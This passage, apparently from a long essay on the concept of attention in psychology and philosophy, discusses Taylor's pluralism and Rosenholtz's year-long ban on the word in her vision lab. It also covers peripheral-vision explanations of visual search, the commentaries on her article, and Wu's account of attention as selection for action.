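The main comparison is with hardness. Engineers measure a metal's hardness by pressing something into it with a known force and seeing how deep a dent it leaves. Rubber would seem harder than steel on this test because it springs back and keeps hardly any dent, so engineers use another instrument for it, a durometer. The metal test measures yield strength, the stress at which a material deforms permanently, while the durometer measures elasticity. For ceramics, engineers measure how fast dry sand wears the material away. These are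 three different properties, but all are ways of resisting pressure from outside, and each suits the materials for which engineers use it.

Subconcepts can differ in four ways: the scale of the investigation, the technique for measuring or manipulating something, the property that makes something count as a case, and the range of things that have this property. Biologists, for example, call two body parts "homologous" if both come from the same part in a common ancestor, as a human arm and a bat's wing do. They also use the term at a smaller scale, for genes with a common ancestor.

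Taylor describes three subconcepts of attention. One comes from spatial cueing experiments with adults. Infants cannot follow the instructions for these, so in one experiment researchers instead showed six-month-olds a ring of objects that included a face and things such as alarm clocks and birds, and recorded where the infants looked and for how long.

The remaining subconcept comes from a 2009 study by Ritobrato Datta and Edgar DeYoe. They wanted to tell where people were attending without relying on behaviour. Participants looked at the centre of a display like a dartboard while the researchers measured activity in their visual cortex with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen. The researchers first told participants which segment to attend to and recorded the pattern of activity for each one. The participants then chose segments secretly,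 and the researchers identified every choice correctly from the scans.

| | Cued adults | Infants | Visual cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | The whole person | The whole person | Areas of the brain |
| Technique | Cue a place and time the response | Track the eyes | Scan the brain |
| What counts as attending to something | Responding faster to it after a valid cue than after an invalid one | Looking at it and not at other things | Showing the activity that went with attending to its location |
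| What the subconcept covers | Adults and the targets they respond to faster | Infants and the objects they look at | Adults and the segments that match the active areas |

These criteria can conflict. An adult who keeps looking at the centre but responds faster to a target at the side after a valid cue is attending to the target by the first criterion, but not by the second. Taylor attributes such differences to researchers' aims and the constraints they work under. Researchers studying bees, for example, track which stimuli the insects fly towards. Prinz's more demanding standard suits his aim of explaining consciousness, so on this view he and Kentridge disagree about GY at least partly because they use different patches.

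However, a new way of measuring something does not always give the word for it a new meaning. A glass thermometer and an infrared one work differently, but both measure temperature. Datta and DeYoe checked their results against what participants said they had attended to. If "attention" in their study simply meant a pattern of activity in the visual cortex, the pattern could not have been wrong, and there would have been nothing to check. They seem to have treated the pattern as evidence of where people were attending. Likewise, if an adult looked straight at a target but forgot to press the button, most psychologists would probably say that the test had missed the person's attention, not that the person had none by that test's definition.

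The comparison with hardness is weaker than it looks, because yield strength and elasticity are different properties, whereas faster responses, gaze and brain activity may all be signs of one thing. If they are, "attention" has fewer meanings than Taylor thinks, which makes Taylor's view less plausible as an account of what the word means. But it would also weaken the eliminativists' complaint that the word has too many meanings.

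### Could "selection" do the same work?

An eliminativist could accept that attention is a patchwork of subconcepts and still propose keeping the subconcepts and dropping the general concept. Taylor replies that scientists need the general concept as a starting point for making new subconcepts. It supplies a strategy, which scientists follow without stating it, of giving the subject several things to select from and finding a way to measure which one the subject selects. Researchers then choose a technique and criterion that fit their aims and constraints, and the result is a new subconcept. With infants, the options were the objects in the ring and the measure was gaze.

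The obvious objection to Taylor's strategy is that it mentions only selection. A researcher testing octopuses could offer them several objects and measure which one they select, without using the word "attention". Hommel and colleagues already recommend studying "behaviorally relevant selection processes", so they could use Taylor's strategy and still give up the word.

Taylor could reply that selection on its own is too broad. Wu has pointed out that a machine that sorts gum balls by size selects among them but doesn't attend to them. A researcher who took "selection" literally might study gum-ball machines or the cells of the immune system. But a longer phrase would solve this, since "selection of information by an animal for a task" excludes the machine and still guides experimental design. Taylor might say that this is just attention under a longer name. If so, the eliminativist has given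 up only a word with misleading associations, and Taylor has shown only that scientists need some general concept, whatever they call it.

Selection also fits some kinds of attention much better than others. All three of Taylor's examples involve selecting something that people can see. But in one standard test of sustained attention, participants wait for a signal that comes after an unpredictable delay and respond as quickly as they can. There is only one signal, so they have nothing to select between. Taylor replies to a similar objection, about attention spread over a whole scene, by saying that attention itself may not require selection, so long as the tests for it do. That doesn't help here, because this test involves no selection between stimuli.

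This is awkward for Taylor. The earlier case for pluralism relied on alerting and executive attention because researchers can define both without mentioning selection, but the later case for keeping the general concept relies on selection as a common guide for research. If selection guides only some research on attention, psychologists may need a separate general concept for alertness, and the word "attention" would cover both for historical reasons.

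Even so, the reply works against one version of eliminativism. Hommel and colleagues criticise psychologists for starting with a vague everyday concept and dividing it up. *GOALIATH*, a later paper on goal-directed behaviour, makes the same complaint and adds that these divisions often split researchers into groups that use different experiments and publish in different journals. But a vague concept can be a good place to start. For example, researchers who extended cueing from places on a screen to items in memory had to notice a similarity between the two before they knew how far it went.

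### Useful words and natural kinds

Chun and colleagues have warned that without the word "attention", researchers would be like blind people who touch different parts of an elephant and don't realise that it is one animal. Kaldas (2022) quotes this warning with approval in *Attention: a descriptive taxonomy*. But the comparison assumes that the researchers are all studying one thing. If they are studying different things, a shared word will only mislead them.

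Kaldas has a better comparison, with "shopping". People can shop online or in person, for goods or services, and economists still find it useful to have one word for all of it. *Attention is doing just fine! Just don't take it too seriously*, a 2025 commentary on vision research, similarly argues that "attention" has worked well as a relatively loose concept, and that concentrating on a single definition can mislead the field.

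Neither argument shows that attention is a natural kind. Gardeners find the word "weed" useful, and it even guides what they do, but a gardener who learns how to kill dandelions learns little about killing bindweed. Similarly, a general concept of attention could help scientists design a test for infants without giving them reason to expect findings about infants' gaze to hold for adults' reaction times. Taylor allows that attention may turn out to be many different faculties.

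Magnus ties natural kinds to usefulness, but he requires success in prediction and explanation, so a rule of thumb for designing experiments isn't enough. If the concept of attention only helps scientists design experiments, attention's status could be like that of emotion on Taylor's earlier account, neither determinately a kind nor determinately not one.

Scientists could keep the word "attention" for some purposes and drop it for others. Taylor and Vickers say that engineers have no use for the word "hard" when the differences between scratching, denting and breaking matter. Taylor later uses the same example to defend a general concept. These views are compatible if engineers use "hardness" to decide what sort of test to develop and more specific terms to report the results. Psychologists could likewise look for "attention" in a new animal and then report that the animal looked longer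 at one object, or responded faster after a cue.

The remaining disagreement is about whether dropping the word would do harm. Taylor and Vickers think that dropping a word unnecessarily does no significant harm, but Taylor's later argument implies that scientists would find it harder to develop new tests without the word "attention". Which view is right about attention depends on how well researchers can work without the word.

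## What was learned from banning the word in a vision laboratory?

In *Visual Attention in Crisis*, Rosenholtz (2024) describes how she banned the word "attention" for a year in her vision laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Lab members also had to avoid or clarify words such as "selection", and she encouraged them not to accept "available resources" as an explanation unless someone could suggest what the resources were. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* put the article online in May 2024 and published 30 commentaries on it in November 2025.

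Rosenholtz suspected that psychologists had sometimes measured the limits of eyesight and called them limits of attention. To find out which results needed attention to explain them, she had to describe the results without assuming it. She followed Francis Bacon, who listed cases in which heat is present, and similar cases in which it is absent, before theorising about heat. Rosenholtz also made two lists, one of results that seem to require some limit beyond those of the eyes, and one of things that people see well despite any such limit.

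No second laboratory did the same work while using the word, so the ban was not an experiment. The group also started from results that other researchers had attributed to attention. Taylor, who argues that scientists need a general concept as a starting point, could reply that the concept supplied the material for both lists.

### Searching for one thing among many

Much of what the group reconsidered goes back to feature integration theory, which Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed in 1980. Their main evidence came from visual search, a task in which people look for a target among other items, called distractors, and press one key if the target is there and another if it is not. Researchers vary the number of items and measure how much time each extra item adds.

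Kieras and Meyer (2026), in *Covert-attention shifting superseded*, reanalysed typical results from an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. Nine or ten people did each task, for 4,000 trials each, with 3 to 18 items on the screen.

| Target | Distractors | Extra time per item, target present | Extra time per item, target absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red vertical bar | Green vertical bars | 1 ms | −1 ms |
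| Red vertical bar | Red horizontal and green vertical bars | 9 ms | 26 ms |
| A 2, as on a digital clock | 5s in the same style | 43 ms | 95 ms |

People find a red bar just as fast among many green bars as among a few, but they take about 2.3 seconds to decide that a display of eighteen 5s contains no 2. In the harder tasks, each extra item adds at least twice as much time when the target is absent as when it is present. This is roughly what we would expect if people checked the items one by one and stopped at the target, because they would check about half the items when it was present and all of them when it was absent.

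According to feature integration theory, the visual system registers simple features, such as colour and orientation, across the whole display at once, but in separate maps. The maps alone do not show that a particular bar is both red and vertical. A person has to attend to the bar to join its features. Attention therefore works as an early gate that most objects must pass through before people recognise them.

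In 1982, Treisman and Hilary Schmidt found that people can mistakenly assign a feature of one object to another. They briefly showed people coloured letters between two black digits, and asked them to report the digits first and then the letters. About a third of the time, people gave one letter the colour of another. This happened even at the centre of gaze, where eyesight is best. According to Treisman's theory, attending to the digits left people with too little attention to join each colour to its letter.

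Treisman and Schmidt adjusted the display time for each person until about 10 per cent of the reported features were wrong. With more time, people would have made no mistakes, and with less, they would have guessed. In between, they know some of the colours and some of the letters but not which colour goes with which letter. Rosenholtz calls this a Goldilocks effect, and almost any theory of vision would predict it.

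### What people see away from the centre of gaze

Feature integration theory has trouble explaining how people perceive scenes so quickly. A 26-millisecond glance at a photograph is enough to distinguish birds or dogs from other animals, but people should learn very little from such a glance if they need attention even to tell a T from an L. Psychologists responded by adding a "diffuse" form of attention that covers a whole scene, or a separate pathway that needs no attention. Rosenholtz compares these additions to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers used to keep the Earth at the centre of the planets' motions. No one has specified what information diffuse attention makes available, or whether people can use it at the same time as focused attention.

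Her alternative starts from peripheral vision, which is vision away from the point of gaze. A person who stares at a cross can easily read a single letter A some way to the side. Rosenholtz, Huang and Ehinger (2012) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Top-Down Attention in Vision* that the same A is hard to identify in the middle of the word BOARD. The letters may seem to spell BORAD, or to run together into shapes that aren't letters. Vision scientists call this crowding. Blur cannot explain it, because enough blur to hide the A inside the word would also hide the A on its own.

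Rosenholtz thinks that the visual system keeps summary statistics of the periphery, such as averages and correlations, rather than a separate record of each item. In her view, these statistics cover overlapping regions that grow larger with distance from the point of gaze. *Demystifying visual awareness* describes her group's model, which computes the statistics in two stages. It first maps how strongly the image matches horizontal, vertical and oblique features of various sizes. It then multiplies pairs of maps point by point and averages the results over each region. The averages show which features tend to occur together, but not exactly where.

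A summary can leave out the fact a person needs. If you know that a tray holds eight counters, and that four are red, four are green, four are round and four are square, you still don't know whether any red counter is square. The model keeps much more information than this, but it leaves similar ambiguities.

To find out what the model preserves, the researchers generate random images with the same statistics as an original. Anything that appears in all these images should be easy to see in the periphery. Images generated from a street scene still show people waiting, cars and a building. If the original is a patch of lines with one tilted differently, the odd line survives. But images based on a T among Ls contain no clear T, while those based on Ls alone contain several. The model therefore predicts that people will easily recognise the street and spot the tilted line, but will have trouble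 finding the T.

It has also made numerical predictions. In a 2015 study by Zhang, Rosenholtz and others, peripheral vision explained 75 per cent of the variance across 10 search conditions. Rosenholtz warns against assuming that the remaining 25 per cent is attention. Ten conditions are not many, but in 2016 Chang and Rosenholtz gave the model a harder test by using it to predict the results of five new pairs of conditions in advance.

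Crowding is hard to explain as a failure of attention, though a defender of the older theory could call it one. Kieras and Meyer note that people in tests of peripheral vision know which item they have to report. Even when they attend to it as well as they can, they still cannot identify it.

The model is incomplete, however. *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* reports that the summary statistics in a closely related model are not enough to match how a scene looks, although they may be enough to explain how well people do various tasks. Other critics consider Rosenholtz's model refuted, partly because it preserves too little information to explain how people recognise faces in some simplified black-and-white pictures. Rosenholtz replied that a model can be wrong in places and still be useful. Her argument about search also relies on direct measurements of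 what people can see in the periphery, which would still be valid even if the model were wrong.

### Searching with the eyes

An old argument in psychology is that people search by moving their attention, rather than their eyes, from item to item. The eyes typically rest on each place for about 250 milliseconds, but each extra item in a simple search adds at most about 90 milliseconds, so people cannot be looking at the items one at a time.

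Kieras and Meyer reject the inference, because people can take in several items each time their eyes come to rest. They simulated a searcher with limited peripheral vision, eye movements and a simple strategy, but no attention that could move separately from the eyes. In the search for a 2 among 5s, they varied how well the searcher could make out shapes away from the centre of gaze. At one setting, the simulation explained 98 per cent of the variance in people's average response times. It averaged 1.5 to 4 eye movements when the target was present and 2.4 to 9.1 when it was absent, depending on the number of items.

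This version never made mistakes, whereas people missed more targets in larger displays. Kieras and Meyer therefore added crowding, a limit on the number of eye movements, and occasional slips in pressing the keys. A more serious problem is that Wolfe and colleagues told participants to keep their eyes on the centre but did not track their eye movements, so no one knows whether participants moved their eyes as the simulation did. The result shows that shifts of attention are not needed to explain these response times, but people might still make them.

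### Two methods that disagree

Psychologists also test whether a judgment needs attention with dual-task experiments, in which people do one task at the centre of the screen and another in the periphery. For example, they might decide whether a group of letters in the centre contains only Ts, only Ls or both, while deciding whether a photograph to one side shows an animal. If they do the peripheral task nearly as well as they do it alone, researchers conclude that it needs little or no attention. Some judgments are easy in search but not in dual tasks, which should not happen if both methods test whether a judgment needs attention.

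| Judgment | In search | In a dual task | Rosenholtz's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a scene contains an animal | Hard | Easy | The search display crowds many scenes together |
| Which colour goes with which orientation | Hard | Easy | The dual task shows only two items, well apart |
| Which way up a shaded cube is | Easy | Hard | The rows of cubes in the search display line up in a way that helps |

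If Rosenholtz is right, both methods mostly measure what people can see in the periphery, and they disagree because their displays differ in clutter. In that case, neither method shows which judgments need attention. Some researchers had explained the results for scenes by proposing that scenes have a special status in the brain. Rosenholtz and colleagues think this proposal is unnecessary, partly because people can also get a rough impression of an array of meaningless shapes.

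She gives a similar explanation for the idea that attention spreads over whole objects. The usual experiment resembles the one that changed Mole's mind, except that the rectangles are visible. After a misleading cue at one end of a rectangle, people respond 10 to 20 milliseconds faster to a target at the opposite end of that rectangle than to an equally distant target in the other rectangle.

Rosenholtz suggests that people sometimes look at the cue, even though the researchers tell them to look at the centre. They have good reason to, because the cue can be right on as many as 80 per cent of trials, and they usually have enough time to move their eyes. When they are looking at the cue, a target in the other rectangle is harder to see because the edges of both rectangles lie in between. This would also explain why the effect is stronger for horizontal rectangles, since peripheral vision is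 better to the sides than above and below. Because the effect is so small, people would need to move their eyes on only a few trials to produce it.

Most of these experiments did not track people's eyes, so this explanation is a guess about what participants did. Researchers could test it by keeping only the trials on which people looked at the centre. If the effect remained, eye movements could not be the cause.

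### When knowing where to look is enough

Peripheral vision cannot explain every benefit of a cue. In cued search, the experimenter marks some items as possible targets, and people often do as well as if only those items were on the screen. The display is the same whichever items the experimenter marks, so the benefit cannot come from the image alone.

In 1993, Palmer, Ames and Lindsey compared people's results with those of an ideal observer, a model that makes the best possible use of the information it has. Their ideal observer had unlimited capacity and processed every item, cued or not. It still did better with a cue, and it explained the human results.

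A simplified example shows why. Suppose there are eight distractors and no target, and each distractor has a 5 per cent chance of looking like the target because vision is noisy. If any of the eight could be the target, the chance of at least one false sighting is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. If the observer knows that only two of them could be the target, they can ignore the other six, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.95², or about 10 per cent, even though they see the items no better than before.

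This does not mean that people have unlimited capacity. Palmer and others have used similar experiments and models to argue that some searches show a limit. The participants in 1993 also complained that searching within a set of four cued items was difficult, though it wouldn't be for an ideal observer.

Whether the ideal observer attends to the cued items depends on what attention is. It doesn't need attention if attention is a way of coping with limited capacity, as Rosenholtz assumes, but it attends to the items by definition if attention is the selection of something for a task, as Wu holds. Rosenholtz says that any reasonable model of vision would use what a person knows, and that we need not "elevate" this by calling it attention. Her argument therefore removes a reason to believe in a special mechanism, but it does not show that people fail to attend in Wu's sense.

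### What still needs explaining

Rosenholtz began the year open to the possibility that there was no further limit to explain. By the end, she thought that several results pointed to one:

- **Inattentional blindness.** People who are busy with one task often miss something unexpected, such as a person in a gorilla suit, but can usually see it once they know to look for it.
- **The cost of doing two things at once.** People often do two tasks worse together than separately, even though two parts of an ideal brain could do them with no loss.
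- **Keeping track of places.** People can follow only a few moving objects at a time, and cannot trace every curve in a tangle at once. They also have trouble seeing the shape formed by a set of red dots and the shape formed by a set of blue ones at the same time.
- **Complicated cues.** People have difficulty using a cue that marks an arbitrary pattern of places.

Peripheral vision may contribute to some of these effects. For example, people who miss the gorilla may have been looking elsewhere, and crowding makes curves harder to trace. But in experiments by Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, a quarter of people missed a conspicuous item while judging which of two crossing lines was longer. That task probably kept their eyes on the centre.

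Any theory must also explain how much people see without trying. Some people who fail to report an unexpected obstacle still move to avoid it. Drivers in the United States, who have to watch the lane, the signs and the other cars, travel an average of more than 600,000 miles per reported accident. Rosenholtz admits that this figure overestimates their safety, since many accidents go unreported, but their record would still be surprising if people saw almost nothing outside the focus of their attention.

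She leaves largely unexplained one group of results, in which attending to something can make it appear slightly larger or higher in contrast. She suspects this may involve mental imagery or some other mechanism. If so, her list of phenomena does not cover everything psychologists call visual attention.

### A limit on complexity

For some years, Rosenholtz thought that not attending to something might be like looking away from it. Attention would shrink the regions over which vision summarises information, and inattention would enlarge them. She gave this up partly because other researchers found that the same regions predicted how well people identified letters in the periphery and told scenes apart. The regions should have differed, because identifying letters should require focused attention and telling scenes apart should require diffuse attention. The theory also still treated attention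 as a gate through which information passes to another process, which might have its own limits.

In the theory she now prefers, all perception, conscious or not, results from performing a task, and there is no gate. The task is like a question about the scene, and what the person perceives is like the answer. Tasks can be as simple as telling a chair from a rabbit, but their complexity is limited.

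Rosenholtz proposes that people are limited in how complex a boundary they can use to separate categories. Complexity here is different from difficulty. On a graph of tables' heights and lengths, a straight line would separate most coffee tables from most dining tables. The task is simple, even though a few in-between tables would cause errors. Other categories might never overlap but be separable only by a line that winds back and forth between them, which makes the task complex. Making two yes-or-no judgments together involves four possible answers instead of two, so the boundary is more complex and performance may suffer.

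The theory also applies to people's general impression of a scene. Rosenholtz suggests that the visual system usually has a background task of distinguishing the current scene from others it might have been. When the main task is complex, the system does the background task more roughly, so a person may miss the gorilla.

This connects many different findings, but no one yet knows how to measure complexity. Rosenholtz mentions the number of neurons a task requires, the curvature of the boundary, and the number of flat surfaces needed to approximate it. These measures might rank the same tasks differently. In her reply to the commentaries, she proposed choosing one measure and a model of how the brain represents images, then testing whether the tasks people find hard to combine are more complex by that measure. Some commentators added that, for this test, people would have to try equally hard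 at every task. Until researchers have such a measure, they risk the circularity that Anderson complained about, because they could call a pair of tasks complex just because people do them badly.

### A revised concept of attention

The Vision Sciences Society announced that Rosenholtz and one other speaker at its 2024 symposium would argue that scientists may be better off without the concept of attention. Her article is less radical. She is willing to use the word for choosing and performing a task, and she hopes to find a single limit and a single flexible mechanism behind the phenomena on her list. Hommel and colleagues don't expect to find either. If Rosenholtz found such a mechanism, her phenomena would meet Boyd's requirement that a natural kind have a common mechanism.

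But under the revised concept, as she says, all perception would require attention. GY would have attended to the disc because he detected it, which would settle the dispute between Prinz and Kentridge by definition. Psychologists would also need another way to distinguish what people attend to from what they see but ignore. They could describe the difference in terms of main and background tasks, but they would have lost the contrast that James used to explain what attention was.

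### The commentaries

Several commentators defended the existing science. Posner (2025), in *Building attention on a firm foundation*, denied that there is a crisis and said the findings on search fit within what is already known about attention. Marisa Carrasco agreed that some researchers define attention badly and overlook peripheral vision, but objected that Rosenholtz had left out the many studies that avoid both mistakes.

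Carrasco and colleagues described work of this kind at the Vision Sciences Society symposium *Selective Visual Attention, Alive and Well!* (2025). They kept the participants, displays and tasks the same and changed only the cue. When they briefly disrupted early visual areas with a magnetic pulse, the effects of involuntary attention disappeared. Disrupting the frontal eye field reduced the effects of voluntary attention.

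Peripheral vision alone cannot explain differences between trials with identical displays. Rosenholtz accepted that comparing such trials was an important step, but replied that a cue also changes what a person knows, so even an ideal observer might benefit from it. This is a good point about cues that predict where the target will be, but, like Anderson's Bayesian account, it has difficulty explaining the effects of cues that predict nothing.

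Wolfe accepted that peripheral vision might explain some puzzles about search, but insisted that any plausible model of search must include selective attention. Rosenholtz answered that search probably runs into limits on tasks, and that she did not know what Wolfe meant by "selective attention". *In defense of attention* (Chapman, Addleman and Störmer, 2025) argues that limits on decisions cannot replace selection in perception.

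Some of the best evidence for selection comes from inattentional blindness. In a 2001 experiment by Most and colleagues, people who tracked white shapes and ignored black ones nearly always noticed an unexpected white shape and nearly always missed a black one. The results reversed when they tracked the black shapes. In a 2007 driving simulation, people followed either blue or gold arrows at each junction until a motorcycle suddenly crossed their path. Fewer people hit the motorcycle when it was the same colour as their arrows. The motorcycle had nothing to do with the arrows, so it is natural to say people were attending to a colour.

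Rosenholtz accepted this as a description of the results but denied that it shows people can attend only to simple features such as colour. Looking out for anything blue may just take less effort than looking out for blue arrows. That is plausible, but her theory still has to explain attention to colour.

Other commentators questioned whether attention is the kind of thing that can be in crisis. Rosenholtz takes her idea of a crisis from Thomas Kuhn, who thought that a science enters one when its accepted theory and methods can no longer deal with important results. Denison (2025), in *Is attention a theory?*, replies that attention is a concept like memory or emotion, not a theory, and that it covers many phenomena that need different explanations. Kristjánsson and Chetverikov, in *Attention is doing just fine! Just don't take it too seriously*, argue for a loose concept by pointing to progress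 in understanding how the brain prioritizes and gathers information. Poth and Poth (2025) fear that a new start would interrupt the gradual accumulation of results.

Wu (2025), in *Mechanistic disunity as attention in crisis*, agrees that scientists should often avoid talking about attention as a mechanism. Wu thinks the real crisis is that they have given the name "attention" to so many different and often vague mechanisms. Prasad and Hommel (2025), in *Crisis, contextualized*, want a more radical change than Rosenholtz does. They think the crisis extends well beyond attention, and that psychologists should give up artificial divisions in the study of the mind.

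### What each side conceded

In her reply, Rosenholtz noted that essentially no one had defended feature integration theory. Kristjánsson, Chetverikov and Denison described it as having been in trouble for a long time. Many commentators also agreed that peripheral vision matters and that there are too many vaguely defined kinds of attention. If vision scientists had already lost confidence in the theory, its failure is not much of a crisis for them. Rosenholtz answered that researchers keep the theory's assumptions even where they have abandoned the theory. For instance, they still assume that some perception is automatic, although whether people notice a conspicuous item depends on how hard their other tasks are.

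Rosenholtz made concessions too. She repeated that inattentional blindness requires something like attention, and agreed that her list should probably include the attentional blink, people's tendency to miss the second of two targets that appear in quick succession. People do better if they have to report only the second target. She accepted that researchers still need to define complexity precisely. She also said she had discussed only vision because she knew it best, not because she thought attention was confined to it.

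The exchange affects how many varieties of attention there are to unify. If psychologists introduced diffuse attention only to rescue a theory that few now defend, it should not count as a separate kind without better evidence. Rosenholtz thinks other divisions may be equally doubtful. People respond to a flash after about 50 milliseconds but may need 400 to use an arrow, and some psychologists treat this as evidence of two mechanisms. She points out that if one arrow pointed to a second arrow, which pointed to the target, people might need 600 milliseconds, but hardly anyone would infer a third mechanism. Similarly, arrows may involve different parts of the brain just because people have to interpret them.

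These examples show that differences in timing or brain location do not prove that there are several mechanisms. Carrasco's evidence is harder to dismiss, because voluntary and involuntary attention also differ in how they change people's sensitivity to contrast, and Rosenholtz said she would not address that difference. Her case for a single mechanism depends on finding a measure of complexity that predicts which tasks people can combine.

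## Does one function unite everything called attention?

Wu thinks cases of attention share a function: in each, a person or an animal selects something in order to respond to it. Wu agrees with the sceptics that scientists have called too many different mechanisms "attention", and denies that any of them is what attention is, but thinks the sceptics were wrong to look for unity among mechanisms.

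### The Many-Many Problem

In *Attention as Selection for Action* (2011), Wu imagines someone who sees a football and a basketball and can kick either ball with either leg. Four kicks are possible, but only one at a time. To kick anything, the person has to link one of the objects they see to one of the movements they could make. Wu calls this the Many-Many Problem, because people usually face many possible inputs and many possible responses. For Wu, attention is selecting an input to guide the response. The same problem comes up in thought. To name the capital of Germany, people have to use what they remember about Germany, not France.

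The link to a response separates attention from other kinds of selection. A gumball-sorting machine selects balls by size, and a neuron selects by firing for one stimulus but not another, but neither performs an intentional action. Wu also requires that the whole subject do the selecting. Retinal cells respond only to certain wavelengths of light, but the person has not selected those wavelengths in order to do something.

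This argument does not depend on limited capacity, which was the whole reason for Broadbent's filter. Someone who could process everything needed for all four kicks would still have to select one, because no one can kick both balls with both legs at once.

### What experimenters take for granted

Wu has defended the claim that people attend to something if and only if they select it for action. In *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, Wu argues only for the weaker claim that selecting something for action is enough for attending to it. This weaker claim gives a rule for experiments: if a subject mentally selects a target to perform a task, the subject attends to that target.

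Wu finds this rule in every standard procedure, not only in search, cueing and tracking. In a memory-span test, people select items to store and report. In the gorilla experiment, they select a ball to count passes.

The way scientists design experiments also supports Wu. They direct attention by giving instructions, and they conclude that a bored participant who ignores them did not pay attention in the right way. Reviewers criticise designs that don't make people select the intended target. Researchers have even found spatial attention in bees by adapting the cueing task. Bees have no neocortex, the part of the brain where researchers have mostly looked for attention in primates, so the evidence that bees attend is their selective response to a place.

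Denis Buehler, a philosopher and Wu's most persistent critic, offers another explanation. He suggests that psychologists choose these tasks because they are clear cases of attention, not because they think every selection for a task is a case of attention. Similarly, a physiologist could study running by filming races without believing that every race involves running.

### Four blanks to fill in

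Wu's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science turns the function into a schema: "subject S m-attends to T to respond R". Here *m* is the mode of attention, such as vision or memory, *T* is the target, and *R* is the response that attention guides. In the laboratory, S is the participant, and the other blanks vary:

| Task | Mode (m) | Target (T) | Response (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dichotic listening | Hearing | One stream of speech | Repeat it |
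| Visual search | Vision | An item in the display | Decide whether it is the one wanted |
| Spatial cueing | Vision | The cued place, then what appears there | Press a button |
| Retro-cueing | Memory | A remembered item | Say whether it has changed |

This helps organize the long lists of kinds of attention. "Visual attention" specifies the mode, "attention to places" specifies the target, and "voluntary attention" describes the mode in another way. One act can fit all three descriptions, so they are not rival accounts of what attention is.

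The last two rows are a test case because psychologists usually class spatial cueing as external attention and retro-cueing as internal attention. Two laboratories developed retro-cueing independently in 2003. According to *Attentional Modulation of Change Detection ERP Components by Peripheral Retro-Cueing*, one of them, Ivan Griffin and Kia Nobre's, combined Posner's cueing with George Sperling's technique of having people report only part of a display they have just seen.

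In a typical version, the participant has to remember several coloured circles, which then disappear. After a pause, an arrow points to where one of them was. Another set of circles then appears, and the participant says whether a colour has changed. According to *Selective attention on representations in working memory*, the arrow usually comes about half a second after the circles first appear. If it comes very soon after they disappear, it may act on a brief, detailed visual trace, and it then works much like a cue given while the circles are still there.

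Researchers can score the task the way they score spatial cueing. In *Feature-based attentional weighting and spreading in visual working memory*, participants remembered three coloured arrows and then saw the word "colour" or "angle", which on 75 per cent of trials correctly indicated which feature would be tested. The researchers compared errors after valid and invalid cues with errors after the word "both", which gave no information.

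At the Vision Sciences Society symposium, Wu argued that spatial cueing and retro-cueing are instances of the same kind of attention. In the schema, a participant in a spatial cueing task attends visually to a place in order to press a button, and a participant in a retro-cueing task attends in memory to a circle in order to report a change. Both do the same sort of thing, but with a different mode and target. Chun and colleagues could therefore accept Wu's claim and still treat external and internal attention as two varieties of that kind.

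Wu's classification has an advantage where the line between perception and memory is unclear. Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, gave people a cue after a faint striped patch had disappeared and asked them to match the patch's orientation. The cue mainly reduced the number of pure guesses and hardly made the other answers more precise, which suggests that it made people more likely to see the patch at all. They may have selected a memory or a perception that was still forming, but either way they selected it in order to report it.

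### A job and the mechanisms that do it

Wu responds to the diversity of mechanisms by drawing on the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of explanation in 1982. The computational level describes what a system does and why. The algorithmic level describes the steps it follows, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry them out. For example, a shopkeeper can add up a bill with an abacus, on paper or with a calculator. The physical parts differ, and the steps may too, but the shopkeeper is adding in each case, so the computational description is the same.

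Wu puts the selection of a target for a response at the top level. Researchers then work out the steps and neurons involved in one task at a time. Desimone and Duncan's biased competition is a possible link between the levels. Wu illustrates it with the fable of a hungry donkey halfway between two identical bales of hay. The donkey will starve unless something favours one bale, such as a decision or a patch of sunlight. Signals from the two bales also compete in its brain, and the donkey can walk to one bale only if its brain favours that bale's signals.

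Hommel and colleagues thought it very unlikely that one set of mechanisms does everything textbooks call attention. Wu would expect them to be right, because selecting a voice to repeat and selecting a remembered circle to report place different demands on a brain. Bees and monkeys may also use quite different neurons to select places. To refute Wu, a sceptic would have to show that these cases don't share a function.

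Wu's theory is compatible with attention having many mechanisms, but it would be just as compatible with attention having only one. The diversity of mechanisms therefore isn't evidence for or against the theory.

A theorist can also start from much the same function and reach a different view of attention. In *What is Attention?* (2021), Krauzlis, Leor Katz and Lupeng Wang define attention as the evolved brain processes that lead to effective selection of behaviour. They identify attention with whatever performs the function, while Wu identifies it with the function itself. "Defence" is similarly ambiguous in football, where it can mean preventing goals or the players who prevent them. If the processes vary, Krauzlis, Katz and Wang have to say that attention varies too, but Wu can say that only its implementation does.

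### Attention as a resource

People often speak of attention as something they can use up. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman built on this idea in 1973, when he identified attention with effort. He contrasted a schoolboy who reads a detective story in class, and so attends to the wrong thing, with one whom the teacher has made drowsy, and who has less attention to give.

Wu points out that the drowsy boy may learn little either because attention is a limited resource or because it uses one, as a car uses petrol without being petrol. Wu prefers the second explanation as the more modest, and adds that Broadbent's theory already had this form, since it distinguished the filter from the channel's limited capacity. Similarly, evidence that a mechanism enables people to select a target fits equally well with the mechanism implementing attention and with it being attention. At the Vision Sciences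 Society symposium, Wu concluded that attention is not a neural mechanism. But Wu leaves open whether it is a resource, and says only that this claim would need a better argument than Kahneman's.

Wu still has to explain how attention can vary in amount. One proposal is to measure how long and how often people select something for a response. Suppose that people choosing conference speakers keep thinking about one philosopher's gender and seldom think about her work. By this measure, they attend more to her gender than to her work, and no one has to measure a mental resource to show it. However, a tired driver may watch the road for as long as a rested one. Wu would have to attribute the difference between the drivers to something that attention depends on, such as energy, and not to the amount of attention.

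### How much a sufficient condition unites

Wu's weak claim, that selection for action is enough for attention, could be true even if there were other kinds of attention that it did not cover, so a pluralist can accept it. Similarly, being a poodle is enough for being a dog, but that fact does not explain what unites poodles and terriers. The strong claim, which would give a full account, adds that attention *always* involves selection for action. Wu makes the strong claim in a talk abstract, *Does Anyone Know What Attention Is?*, but argues in the later defence that experiments and ethics need only the weak one.

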